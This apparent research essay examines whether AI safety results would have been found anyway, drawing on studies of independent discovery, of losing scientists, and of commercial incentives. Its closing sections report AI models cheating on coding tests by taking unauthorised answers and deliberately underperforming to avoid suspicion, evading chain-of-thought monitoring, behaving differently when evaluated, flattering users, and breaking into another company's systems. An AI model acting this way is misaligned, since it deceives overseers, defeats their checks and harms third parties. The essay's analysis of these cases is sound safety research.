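Some of the head start did carry over. By 2021 OpenAI had used RLHF to train models to summarise whole books, a task whose results people find hard to check directly. Christiano also argued that implementing one idea teaches researchers how to implement later ones, even very different ones. Researchers can gain that experience without waiting for larger models, but neither he nor Habryka tried to estimate how many months it saved.

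## How often others make the same discovery

Böhm and colleagues came close to developing RLHF for language models without any stated safety motive, but we can't tell from one near-duplicate how replaceable research usually is. That requires evidence about many discoveries, which scholars have been collecting for more than a century.

### Lists of repeated discoveries

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* cites a 1922 list by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas of nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Carl Scheele and Joseph Priestley both discovered oxygen, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for patents on the telephone at almost the same time. Ogburn thought such inventions depended on what a society already had. Once people had boats and steam engines, for example, somebody was very likely to combine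 them.

Many of the duplicates on the list are far apart in time. Immanuel Kant proposed in 1755 that the solar system formed from a cloud of matter, and Laplace proposed it again in 1796. A second discovery 41 years later would be of little use to someone who needed the result within a few years. The two theories also differed, and Ogburn and Thomas acknowledged that Pierre-Simon Laplace's was more detailed. They left the circulation of the blood off the list because William Harvey's contribution differed so much from that of an earlier writer, Andrea Cesalpino.

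*Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes a 1961 claim by Robert Merton, a pioneer of the sociology of science, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples." On this view, duplication is normal, and a discovery with only one discoverer needs explaining. Often the explanation is simply that once a discovery is widely known, nobody has a reason to make it again. Henry Cavendish's work is a partial test of this, because many of his discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them anyway.

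Merton (1963) pointed out that many people had noticed different people making the same discovery, including scientists, historians, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists. But his claim is hard to test, because when a discovery has only one discoverer, a supporter can always say that others would have made it had they not heard about it first. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton himself calling the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible."

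### A model based on chance

A list of repeated discoveries can't tell us how common they are, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made and those that nobody made. In the late 1970s the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tried to fill the gap with a model in which duplication happens by chance. Suppose that many researchers each have a small, independent chance of making a certain discovery, and that on average μ of them succeed. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability that exactly k people make the discovery is

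P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

If a discovery has one discoverer on average, there is a 37 percent chance, or e^(−1), that nobody makes it, a 37 percent chance that exactly one person does, and a 26 percent chance that two or more do.

| Average number of discoverers (μ) | Nobody | One person | Two or more | Share of actual discoveries with only one discoverer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 77% |
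| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 58% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 31% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 16% |

A long list of discoveries that several people made independently doesn't show that discoveries are inevitable. If possible discoveries had an average of one discoverer each, many would be made more than once, but more than a third would never be made, and most of those made would depend on one person.

Most successful researchers could share their discovery with someone else even if most discoveries were made by only one person. If 1,000 possible discoveries had an average of one discoverer each, there would be 1,000 successes in all. About 368 of those would belong to people who were the only ones to make their discovery, and the other 632 to people who shared one.

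The model's weak point is that it gives every possible discovery the same μ. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, compared the Poisson distribution with four datasets, including 264 cases from Merton and 1,434 from Simonton. In all four, discoveries with many discoverers were more common than the model predicts. The same is true of Ogburn and Thomas's list, where about a dozen entries name five or more people. The model with an average of one would predict about two.

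A likely reason is that researchers crowd into some problems and ignore others. Suppose half of all possible discoveries have an average of 1.9 discoverers and the other half have 0.1. The overall average is still one, but 53 percent of the discoveries are never made, compared with 37 percent if every discovery had an average of one discoverer. To judge whether someone else would have reached a particular safety result, it therefore helps more to know how many people were working on that problem than how often scientists duplicate each other in general.

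Li and colleagues nevertheless think Merton was right that breakthroughs are inevitable. But part of their evidence relies on a loose definition of duplication. They looked for influential papers that displaced the same earlier paper, meaning later authors cited the new work and stopped citing the old. One of their examples is the double helix. In 1953, James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure, Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling published supporting work, and both papers displaced an incorrect three-stranded model. However, Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's unpublished data, so the two pairs weren't working independently.

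Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, used citation patterns to find physics papers that looked like duplicates of others from the same year. They then checked by hand the 80 matched papers that had more than 300 citations each. Of these, 34 reported independent simultaneous discoveries, 30 were cases where the same authors had spread one finding over several papers, and 16 were neither. Because Kim and colleagues chose papers that already looked like duplicates, these figures don't measure how often duplication happens in physics.

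### Races to publish a protein's structure

Measuring how often others make the same discovery requires a record of everyone who finished a project, including the teams that finished second. Structural biology has such a record in the Protein Data Bank. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and journals require them to upload each structure to the database before publication. The database keeps the structure secret until about the time the paper appears, usually two to six months after the upload.

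In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) counted a race when two teams had each deposited the same or a very similar structure before the other's became public. In one example, a team at the University of California, Irvine deposited a structure on March 27, 2013, and a team at Leiden University deposited nearly the same one a week later. Irvine's became public in June and Leiden's in August. The Leiden team learned of the rival paper only while a journal was reviewing its own.

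Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of the 67,297 projects in their sample, or about 5 percent. That figure includes the winners, so a project's chance of being beaten at this late stage was lower, about 3 percent. The 822 structural biologists who answered a survey put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27 percent on average. The question was about a very promising project, but the true figure for comparable projects in the database was 8 percent, so they still overestimated the risk by a factor of about three. Only 9 percent of the people Hill and Stein contacted replied, and some may have been thinking of looser kinds of overlap.

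The data don't show that 95 percent of these structures would have stayed unknown without the team that solved them. Hill and Stein were studying what happens to scientists who lose a race, so they counted only teams that had already finished when a rival's structure came out. They also dropped near-ties, including races in which the two structures came out less than two weeks apart. Among projects with the necessary dates, they found 979 teams that lost after depositing a structure, and another 1,778 that lost after collecting their experimental data but before depositing. Even this larger count leaves out teams that gave up, and teams that would have started a year later if the answer hadn't already been public. Nobody can observe that last group directly, though studies of what happens after scientists die or lose their posts come closer to doing so.

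The dates also give a rough idea of how much sooner the winning team's work made a result available. When the losing team had already deposited its structure, that structure came out about four months after the winner's on average. When the losing team had only collected its data, the gap was about two years, but that overstates the time gained, because many of these teams used the delay to add more structures and broaden their papers. When a rival has nearly finished, the winner's work plausibly brings the result forward by a few months. The database gives no estimate for the many projects without a known rival.

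Safety research differs from structural biology in ways that could make the figures higher or lower. Structural biologists agree that a protein's shape is worth finding, and most teams use the same technique to find it. Safety researchers often disagree about what the problem is, so two of them are less likely to produce the same result. But they usually share early findings more freely, which lets a second group drop a project long before it has anything to publish. Duplication would then be rare in the published record even if another group would often have made the same discovery.

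### Discoveries nobody else was near

Some discoveries seem to have had no second discoverer close behind. General relativity is a better candidate than special relativity, which is often suggested. The mathematician David Hilbert was working on general relativity's final equations at the same time as Einstein in 1915, but he was building on ideas that Einstein had published from 1907 onwards. His work therefore shows only that somebody else could have finished the theory once Einstein had started it. For special relativity, Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had much of the mathematics, and Einstein later said the theory was ripe for discovery in 1905.

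Others might soon have published some of the first results of information theory, but Claude Shannon worked out much of the subject in one go. Without him, that might have taken several people five to twenty years, so a duplicate of his first result would have replaced only part of his work.

Neglected work is a cleaner test, since others can't have stopped looking because of a result they hadn't heard of. The mathematician Évariste Galois died in 1832, and his main work on equations wasn't published until 1846. Nobody seems to have duplicated it in between. In the 1940s Barbara McClintock found that some genetic elements in maize move from place to place, but most geneticists dismissed the idea until molecular biologists confirmed it decades later. Neglect also limited how much good these discoveries did at first, as it did with Mendel's laws.

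Some discoveries also came surprisingly late. René Laennec invented the stethoscope in 1816, although doctors had listened to patients' bodies since ancient times and could easily have made a simple wooden tube. In 1899 Frank Morley found that when each angle of any triangle is divided into three equal parts, the neighbouring dividing lines meet at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Mathematicians had studied triangles for two thousand years without noticing this. These cases count against the premise that people soon have an idea once they have the tools for it. Morley's theorem had no practical use, so few people had reason to look for it, but doctors plainly had a use for the stethoscope.

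### Did science have to turn out this way?

Philosophers have argued about the broader question of whether any successful science would have reached the same results as ours. Inevitabilists think it would have, and contingentists think it could have reached different ones. Ian Hacking summed up the inevitabilists' challenge to contingentists as "put up or shut up", meaning that anyone who thinks science could have gone differently should describe a convincing alternative. Among the historians who have tried, Hasok Chang argues that chemistry need not have abandoned phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning materials gave off, when it did, and Gregory Radick has explored how the study of heredity might have developed without giving genes such a central place.

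Aylward (2019), in *Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation*, objects that Hacking's challenge treats inevitability as true until someone disproves it. Aylward considers several grounds for doing so. One of them, that a discovery had to happen because the idea was "in the air," resembles the view that others would reach AI safety results anyway. But the social conditions that put the idea there might have been different. An inevitabilist can reply that the discovery was inevitable given those conditions, but that is a much weaker claim. Arguing that the conditions were inevitable too requires a claim about the whole of human history.

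The same difficulty arises in AI safety. By 2023, many ideas were circulating among safety researchers partly because earlier researchers had built a field in which people discussed them. Even if a result was inevitable by then, the field's earlier work may have made it so.

Another philosopher, Ian James Kidd, thinks we should presume contingency instead, since saying that a discovery was inevitable requires a good deal of confidence. Aylward rejects both presumptions and recommends judging each result separately. That seems right for safety research, where a technique for improving chatbots and a theorem about ideal reasoning have little in common. But the philosophers mainly argue about what science would have found, and someone with a deadline also needs to know when it would have been found.

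### Duplicates within AI safety

In a language model, a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to tell what the model is representing. To address this, researchers train a small extra network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the model's internal activity accurately by combining only a few items from a much larger set. They hope each item will correspond to one recognisable thing. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues posted a paper on September 15, 2023 showing that the method worked fairly well on small language models. Anthropic published a very similar finding 19 days later in *Towards Monosemanticity*.

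Going by those dates alone, Cunningham and colleagues gained less than three weeks. But both groups built on *Toy Models of Superposition*, a September 2022 paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere that analysed the problem and suggested this general approach to solving it. Lee Sharkey, who later worked with Cunningham, tried the approach with colleagues at Conjecture and posted promising early results that December, where Anthropic's researchers could read them. Either group's 2023 work could probably have replaced the other's, but that doesn't show whether anyone else would have produced the 2022 paper.

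Inoculation prompting is a more recent case. It trains a model on flawed examples without teaching it the flaw, by openly asking for the flaw during training. Two papers on it appeared within days of each other in October 2025, one by Daniel Tan and colleagues and the other by Nevan Wichers and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic. In one of Tan's experiments, the training examples were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and the researchers told the model that it always spoke Spanish. When they later removed that instruction, the model still used capitals but answered in English.

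Both papers call the method "inoculation prompting", a name that two groups would be unlikely to choose separately. The groups had probably been in touch before publishing, though each may still have had the idea on its own. Groups that find out about each other's work sometimes agree to publish at the same time. When they do, a gap of a few days between the papers is little evidence of how long either group would have taken alone.

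Both pairs of papers came largely from people who were already worried about misaligned AI, so they are good evidence that one safety researcher can often replace another. They don't show that anyone would have done the work if the field hadn't existed. For sparse autoencoders, there is a little evidence from outside the field. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic about AI catastrophe, used a related technique to find interpretable patterns in a language model. But safety researchers did most of the work that turned the approach into a busy area of research two years later.

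Other safety results have no known duplicate. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. They drew on older work that treats probabilities as betting prices, but nobody else seems to have been close to the same result. Few people were working on the question, so we would expect no duplicate if duplication depends on how many people work on a problem.

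Even when both groups speak publicly, it can be hard to tell whether they made a discovery independently. Suppose an AI company announces that its model has searched a public database and found a new kind of enzyme. A university team then says that it had already found the enzyme and had discussed it with that model before publishing. The company replies that it doesn't train the model on users' conversations. Outsiders would have no easy way to check whether the search was independent, or how far the company's staff had guided it.

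If the search was independent, the university team would presumably have published the finding anyway, and the company's work only brought it forward by the time the team still needed. If the team's work influenced the search, the case is not evidence of how often separate groups make the same discovery. Few people would have known that both groups had the result if the company had never publicised its own.

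## What happens to a field when it loses scientists

Economists have studied what other researchers do when one suddenly disappears. If others can do the missing researcher's work, they should soon take it over.

Most departures are poor evidence of how losing scientists affects a field, because scientists often leave a topic when they think it has run out of good problems, and work on it would have declined anyway. A sudden death, a political purge or the collapse of a state is better evidence, since it has little to do with how promising someone's research is. Economists call such an event a natural experiment because it divides people into groups almost as a random trial would.

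Researchers then compare the people or topics that suffered a loss with similar ones that didn't. Suppose a chemist dies and her collaborators go from ten papers a year to eight, while comparable chemists who didn't lose a collaborator go from ten to nine. The death accounts for one of the two papers lost each year.

### The collaborators left behind

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) used this method on 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly, at an average age of 57. They followed the medical school faculty who had written papers with each scientist, an average of about 47 per scientist. They matched each collaborator with someone at a similar career stage and with a similar record, whose own eminent coauthor was still alive. After a scientist died, the collaborators' quality-adjusted output of papers fell by 5 to 8 percent and stayed lower.

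Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the dead scientists' collaborators had lost a source of ideas that they couldn't replace. Output fell most among collaborators who worked on similar topics to the dead scientist, or who had worked with someone whose papers were heavily cited. If skills were the main loss, close and recent collaborators should have suffered most, but their output fell only slightly more than that of others, and the difference could be chance. Nor did the loss of useful contacts seem to explain the decline, since collaborators of scientists with good connections at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, did no worse than the rest.

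*Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), by Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell, found that an inventor's early death reduced their co-inventors' earnings and patents for years. Both studies followed individuals, though, and a field can recover even if some of its members don't.

### Who takes over the work

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened to subfields after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They collected the papers that each scientist had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. For each paper, an algorithm found others on closely related topics by comparing keywords, titles and abstracts, and the researchers treated each cluster as a subfield. They compared the 3,076 subfields that had lost a leading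 scientist with 31,142 subfields built around papers by eminent scientists who were still alive.

One of the 452 was Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003. The researchers matched a 1998 paper from his laboratory, on how yeast forms spores, with ten papers from the same journal and year, including one about hepatitis C. Each of the ten had a similar number of authors and citations, and a senior author of similar age.

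After a scientist died, their former coauthors published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Coauthors had written only about 11 percent of the papers, so the gain was larger than the loss. The study's estimate for the total is a 5.2 percent rise, but it is too imprecise to rule out no change.

The count behind this apparent full recovery leaves out the dead scientist's own papers, both before and after the death, so it doesn't show whether others made up for the papers the scientist would have gone on to write. The recovery was also gradual, with outsiders' contributions growing for years. Five years after a death, they were large enough to offset the coauthors' losses.

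The newcomers' total output didn't rise either. They wrote more in the dead scientist's subfields and less in others, so part of the loss moved to those other subfields. If a safety researcher abandons one important problem to take over another, the field similarly loses work on the first.

Fields can also lose scientists to emigration rather than death. After the Soviet Union collapsed, 1,051 of its 12,224 active mathematicians emigrated. They had published about twice as much as those who stayed. *Which Peers Matter?*, by Borjas and Doran, tests the effect of this loss by comparing remaining mathematicians who had lost many of their peers with those who had lost few.

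The emigrants weren't a random sample, so this comparison could mislead if, for example, people were leaving the most successful topics. To address this, Borjas and Doran used surnames to estimate how many of each mathematician's peers were Jewish. Jewish mathematicians had more reason to leave, because of anti-Semitism at home and automatic citizenship in Israel. Hardly anyone foresaw the collapse, so few could have chosen a topic in the 1980s expecting its Jewish researchers to emigrate.

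When an extra 10 percent of the mathematicians working on similar topics left, those who stayed published about 7 percent more each year. Losing colleagues from the same department had no consistent effect. Losing coauthors made no difference on average, but the 5 percent of mathematicians with the most accomplished coauthors published about 8 percent less for every 10 percent of their coauthors who left.

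The mathematicians who stayed probably gained from less competition for research posts, funds and students. That made up for some of the lost work, though perhaps not all. If the emigrants had written 10 of every 100 papers on a topic, a 7 percent increase in the other 90 would replace about six of the ten. The emigrants also kept publishing abroad, so mathematics still had their work even though Soviet institutions lost it.

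The opposite happened in the United States, which received 336 of the emigrants. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that Americans working on topics similar to the newcomers' published less. The newcomers' own papers roughly filled the gap, with no sign that the total had grown much. New mathematics PhDs were already struggling to find work, with 12 percent unemployed in 1991.

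In a field with more qualified people than jobs, this is good evidence that others would reach the same results anyway, because adding or removing one person mainly changes who does the work. The evidence is weaker when an employer can't find an equally good replacement or doesn't look for one.

German universities faced that problem after 1933, when the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed, using records from 1925 to 1938. Their productivity didn't depend on how many colleagues their university had lost, or on how good those colleagues were. (Doctoral students who lost their supervisors did suffer, according to an earlier study by Waldinger.)

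But the universities' output fell. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the dismissals with the damage done by Allied bombing. Losing 10 percent of the scientists reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10 percent of the buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and that loss didn't last.

The two results are compatible because the remaining scientists could work as well as before without making up for the people who had gone. But many of those people continued their careers in Britain or the United States, so the damage to science was smaller than the lasting damage to German departments.

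### The same amount of work in a different direction

Outsiders who moved into an eminent scientist's subfield after the scientist died brought more recent ideas from elsewhere to its central questions, rather than simply continuing the scientist's research. Most had done little or no work in the subfield while the scientist was alive. Azoulay and colleagues found that papers citing no earlier work from the subfield became about 14 percent more common, while papers that did cite such work became no more common.

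The outsiders' papers were also unusually influential. They published about 38 percent more papers that ended up among the most cited 1 percent in medicine and biology, but no more papers that ended up in the bottom quarter.

It seems more likely that outsiders had stayed away because they didn't want to compete with someone so eminent than because powerful scientists had kept them from money and journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 scientists sat on an NIH panel that judged grant applications, and only three edited a journal. Newcomers' output rose by about 13 percent after the death of a scientist with more citations than the median for the group, and by about 4 percent, which could be chance, after the death of one with fewer.

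So a field can replace a scientist's output without replacing their approach. Suppose ten people work on ways to detect deception in AI models, and one of them has an approach that nobody else is pursuing. That person leaves, and a newcomer with a different approach takes their place. The field produces as many papers as before, but the first approach has disappeared, perhaps for good. Someone who only counts papers will miss this loss, though it matters to anyone who needed that method.

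The change can be an improvement. The subfields that drew the most newcomers had been losing momentum in the eminent scientist's last years. So a researcher can harm a field's direction by staying, even while producing good papers. But AI safety is a young field, and according to the same study, a dominant figure may help a young field by getting people to build on shared methods.

The history of mathematics before 1990 is better evidence that a line of research can stay missing for a long time. For decades the Soviet authorities restricted travel, foreign publication and letters abroad, so Soviet and American mathematicians worked largely apart. Both communities were large and had excellent mathematicians, but they specialised in very different areas. Borjas and Doran counted papers from the late 1980s and found that Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every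 American one, although Americans published about three times as much overall. In statistics, Soviet mathematicians published only 0.06 papers for every American one.

Part of the difference came from individuals. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that attracted talented students such as Vladimir Arnold, and Americans did much less work in the areas the two developed. In the United States, John Milnor and Raoul Bott started a productive line of work in topology that Soviet mathematicians never matched.

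The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been unable to solve a problem for 20 years, and he had asked everyone in America who might have known the answer. When contact resumed, he asked a Soviet visitor about it and found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

This is some of the strongest evidence for the lasting-difference view, since a whole country's able mathematicians had left useful work undone for decades. But the gaps had other causes too. Statistics was politically dangerous in the Soviet Union, and research that needed computers was underfunded. Many Soviet journals were also available in English translation, so some Americans may have left a topic alone because they knew Soviet mathematicians had covered it.

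Scientists who were isolated from each other sometimes still duplicated results. In January 1962 NASA announced that a satellite had discovered a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had found the same belt in 1959, and English translations of the Soviet reports had been available since 1960.

### How far this applies to AI safety

These studies count papers, citations, grants and patents. None of them checks whether anyone later found a particular result that the missing scientist would have reached. A safety topic could regain its usual number of papers within a year while the one safeguard it needed remained unfinished.

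The studies also measure only the loss of a scientist's later work. The median age at death among the 452 life scientists was 61, and everything they had already published, taught or built was still available to others. The studies are therefore much better evidence about what would have happened to RLHF if Christiano had stopped working on it after 2017 than about what would have happened if he had never started. His former colleagues did continue the work after he left OpenAI.

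The size of the field also matters. American medical schools and academic hospitals had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, so a subfield that lost its leader had many trained people nearby. AI safety is far smaller, and some of its problems have only a handful of researchers. If the few people working on logical induction had given up before finishing it, there would have been no large group in related areas to take their place. Many more people could take over work that mostly needs skill in training and testing models, because any good machine learning engineer could learn to do it.

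Azoulay and colleagues doubt that their results apply everywhere. They expect insiders to take over where research needs expensive, specialised equipment, since insiders control access to it. They also leave open whether the results hold in companies, where the market influences which problems people work on. Both doubts apply to safety research on the most capable models, which outsiders with better ideas can't easily enter because it requires a great deal of computing power and often a job at the company that owns the model.

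On the Impact of Social Sciences blog, Waldinger raised a similar doubt about the German results, because science now relies much more on costly equipment than it did in the 1930s. The finding that people mattered more than buildings might not hold for a safety team that kept its staff but lost its computing budget.

The Soviet mathematicians who stayed benefited because the emigrants left posts vacant, but a company can abolish the posts instead. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, after its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. Leike soon joined Anthropic to continue similar work. As with the emigrant mathematicians, the old employer lost much more than the field did, but a move between companies can still delay a project by months. Even a complete recovery that took five years, as it did in the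 life sciences, would help little if dangerous systems arrived within three years.

Records of departures from safety teams could help show whether others would have reached the same results anyway. Counting papers before and after a departure wouldn't be enough, because people often leave when they disagree with their employer or think a project is failing. The most useful cases would be departures for reasons unrelated to the work, such as illness, a visa refusal or a partner's new job. Researchers could compare the topics those people left with similar topics that lost nobody. They would need to record whether the employer filled the post, where the replacement came from and whether the person who left continued the work elsewhere.

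Safety teams could write down which results they expect to produce over the next two years, and how. When somebody left, researchers could check whether anyone produced those results, by what method and how late. That would measure time gained directly, which papers and citations can't do. The sample would be small. Companies also don't publish all their safety research, so researchers would need access to internal records to tell a lost result from an unpublished one.

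## Which safety problems commercial pressure makes developers solve

If an AI company lost its whole safety team, it would still need a product that people would pay for. Its other engineers, who far outnumber safety researchers, would have to take over some of the team's problems. But some safety problems don't affect sales, and the company might never work on those.

### Four conditions

Commercial pressure solves a safety problem if four things happen:

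1. The fault shows when people use the system.
2. Customers or regulators penalise the developer for it.
3. The developer can measure whether a change has fixed it.
4. The fix costs the developer less than the fault does.

A fault can do great harm and still cost the developer little. Suppose a fault does $100 million of damage, the developer bears $15 million of that in lost sales and compensation, and a fix costs $30 million. The world would gain from the fix, but the developer would lose money on it. If a regulator adds a $20 million fine, fixing the fault becomes $5 million cheaper than leaving it.

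Customers can put pressure on a developer without understanding how its system works. Someone who knows nothing about programming can tell that an app keeps crashing. But customers can only react to results they can check, and usually only after something has gone wrong.

Ben Garfinkel, who has criticised some of the classic arguments about AI risk, argues that some products can't exist until somebody solves the safety problem. His example is a household cleaning robot. A simple hand-written goal, such as minimising dust, would produce the wrong behaviour. There isn't enough suitable data for the robot to learn by copying people, and existing ways of learning a goal from human judgments probably aren't good enough either. Garfinkel finds it more natural to conclude that nobody will have a very capable cleaning robot until alignment techniques improve than that companies will build powerful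 and destructive dust-minimisers if alignment research is too slow.

He disputes the assumption that making a system capable and giving it the right goals are separate jobs, so that developers could finish the first long before the second. For the cleaning robot, they are largely the same job. But the example depends on the owner being able to see the broken vase, and a robot that cleaned well but also recorded the neighbours' conversations would still sell well.

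### Safety scores that rise with capability

If Garfinkel is right, some safety properties should improve as models become more capable, even if nobody works on them separately. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for such properties among the safety tests researchers used at the time.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capabilities score. To do this they took the models' results on twelve ordinary benchmarks, such as maths problems and common-sense questions, and found the weighted combination on which the models differed most. This one number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. Their measure was Spearman's correlation, which is, when there are no ties,

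ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models come 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 4th on capability and 2nd, 1st, 3rd and 4th on safety, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80 percent. A negative figure means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

| What the benchmark measured | Correlation with capability |
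|---|---|
| Knowing what is morally acceptable | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Giving answers that judges prefer (two benchmarks) | 62% and 79% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Being as confident as its accuracy warrants | 20% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safeguards (three methods) | −28% to −43% |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −67% |
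| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81% to −88% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. By that standard, around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. Ren and colleagues inferred that if a benchmark captures a real safety property and also tracks capability closely, that property will probably improve in later models even if current ones do badly. They advised safety researchers to work on problems that will persist as models grow.

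That supports the comes-anyway view for some problems and contradicts it for others, but both conclusions need caution. The more capable models may also have had more safety training, and if so, some of the improvement came from the work that the correlation suggests is unnecessary. Ren and colleagues partly addressed this by testing base models, which haven't had chat training. The correlation was still 70 percent for misconceptions and 64 percent for one of the preference benchmarks.

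A more serious objection is that a benchmark can fail to measure the property that matters. Knowledge of ethics rose with models' capability, but good behaviour in text-based adventure games tended to fall, with a correlation of −50 percent between good behaviour and capability. Ren and colleagues themselves wrote that if dangerous edge cases persist in more capable models, current preference benchmarks fail to capture them.

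We also can't use a correlation between rankings to predict when models will be safe enough. If three models score 50, 51 and 52 percent, in order of capability, the correlation is perfect, but each model is still wrong about half the time. The study also compared models from 2024, and developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, which may have changed the pattern.

### Nine problems

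Some properties that don't improve with capability will still improve if customers demand them. The table applies the four conditions to nine problems. The verdicts are rough judgments about what developers would do without safety researchers.

| Problem | Shows in use? | Who penalises it? | Can the developer measure a fix? | Does a fix pay? | Would developers solve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
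| Not following instructions | Yes | Customers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offensive output | Usually | Customers, press | Mostly | Usually | Mostly |
| False statements | If the user can check | Customers | Partly | Usually | Partly |
| Misuse | Sometimes | Mainly governments | Partly | If governments insist | Partly |
| Cheating on coding tests | If it is clumsy | Customers | Partly | Usually | The clumsy kind |
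| Flattery | Slowly | Few people, unless it is extreme | Yes | Often not | Only if extreme |
| Hidden goals | Perhaps not until too late | Nobody | Poorly | Unknown | Probably not |
| Behaving differently when tested | Rarely | Few people | Poorly | Unknown | Only in part |
| Harm to third parties | If someone traces it | Governments, courts | Varies | Often not | After a scandal |

RLHF became commercially valuable because a model that follows instructions is close to the product customers want to buy. Offensive output takes little effort to reduce. After Grok's "MechaHitler" posts in July 2025, xAI changed the chatbot's instructions within days, even though the Pentagon was still willing to do business with the company. Unequal treatment is harder for customers to notice, because someone who is refused a loan doesn't see how the model would have treated another applicant.

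Customers complain about false statements when they find them, and more capable models answer more questions correctly. But Ren and colleagues found that calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, had little to do with capability. Chat models were also worse calibrated than base models, with an average calibration error 11.5 percent higher. A customer who can't check a wrong answer may still be satisfied with it if the model sounds sure.

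A criminal who gets help with a cyberattack won't complain to the developer, so most of the pressure to prevent misuse has to come from governments. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now all restrict the versions of their models that are best at hacking to approved users. Restricting access limits who can misuse a model without making the model itself any harder to misuse.

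A coding model can sometimes pass tests by cheating, for example by reading the expected answers. The customer finds out when the software fails. More careful cheating is harder to catch. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case Anthropic documented, in which a version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." If customers punish only the cheating they notice, developers have the most reason to fix cheating that is easy to detect.

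Flattery is different because many people like it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days, after users complained that it praised almost anything they wrote. The company said afterwards that its tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the update. Commercial pressure corrected this extreme case, but a model that is slightly too agreeable may sell better than an honest one.

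Users don't complain about a model's hidden goal while the model is serving them well. The main way to look for one is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra models could evade this monitoring when testers told them to, but it found no sign that they hid their reasoning inside unrelated text. In its tests, Astra also broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. However, Transformer, a publication about AI, points out that Astra is also remarkably good at noticing when it is being evaluated, so it may behave better in tests than elsewhere. Companies have a commercial reason to want tests that predict how a model behaves in ordinary use, but much less reason to worry about a rare situation that no customer has yet been in.

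The clearest recent harm to a third party came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI deactivated one of the models involved and began isolating its test environments. In August, OpenAI announced wider monitoring and more alignment research in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing the breach and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 percent.

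So a developer will make substantial sacrifices after harming another company, at least when the victim is easy to identify and the government is paying attention. Members of Congress had already responded to the breach by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. Rep. Ted Lieu's office was still promoting the bill. But the safeguards came after the break-in, and they put OpenAI at a greater disadvantage if its rivals don't follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some work on its models days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue. Both companies were preparing to go public.

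### What tests before release catch and miss

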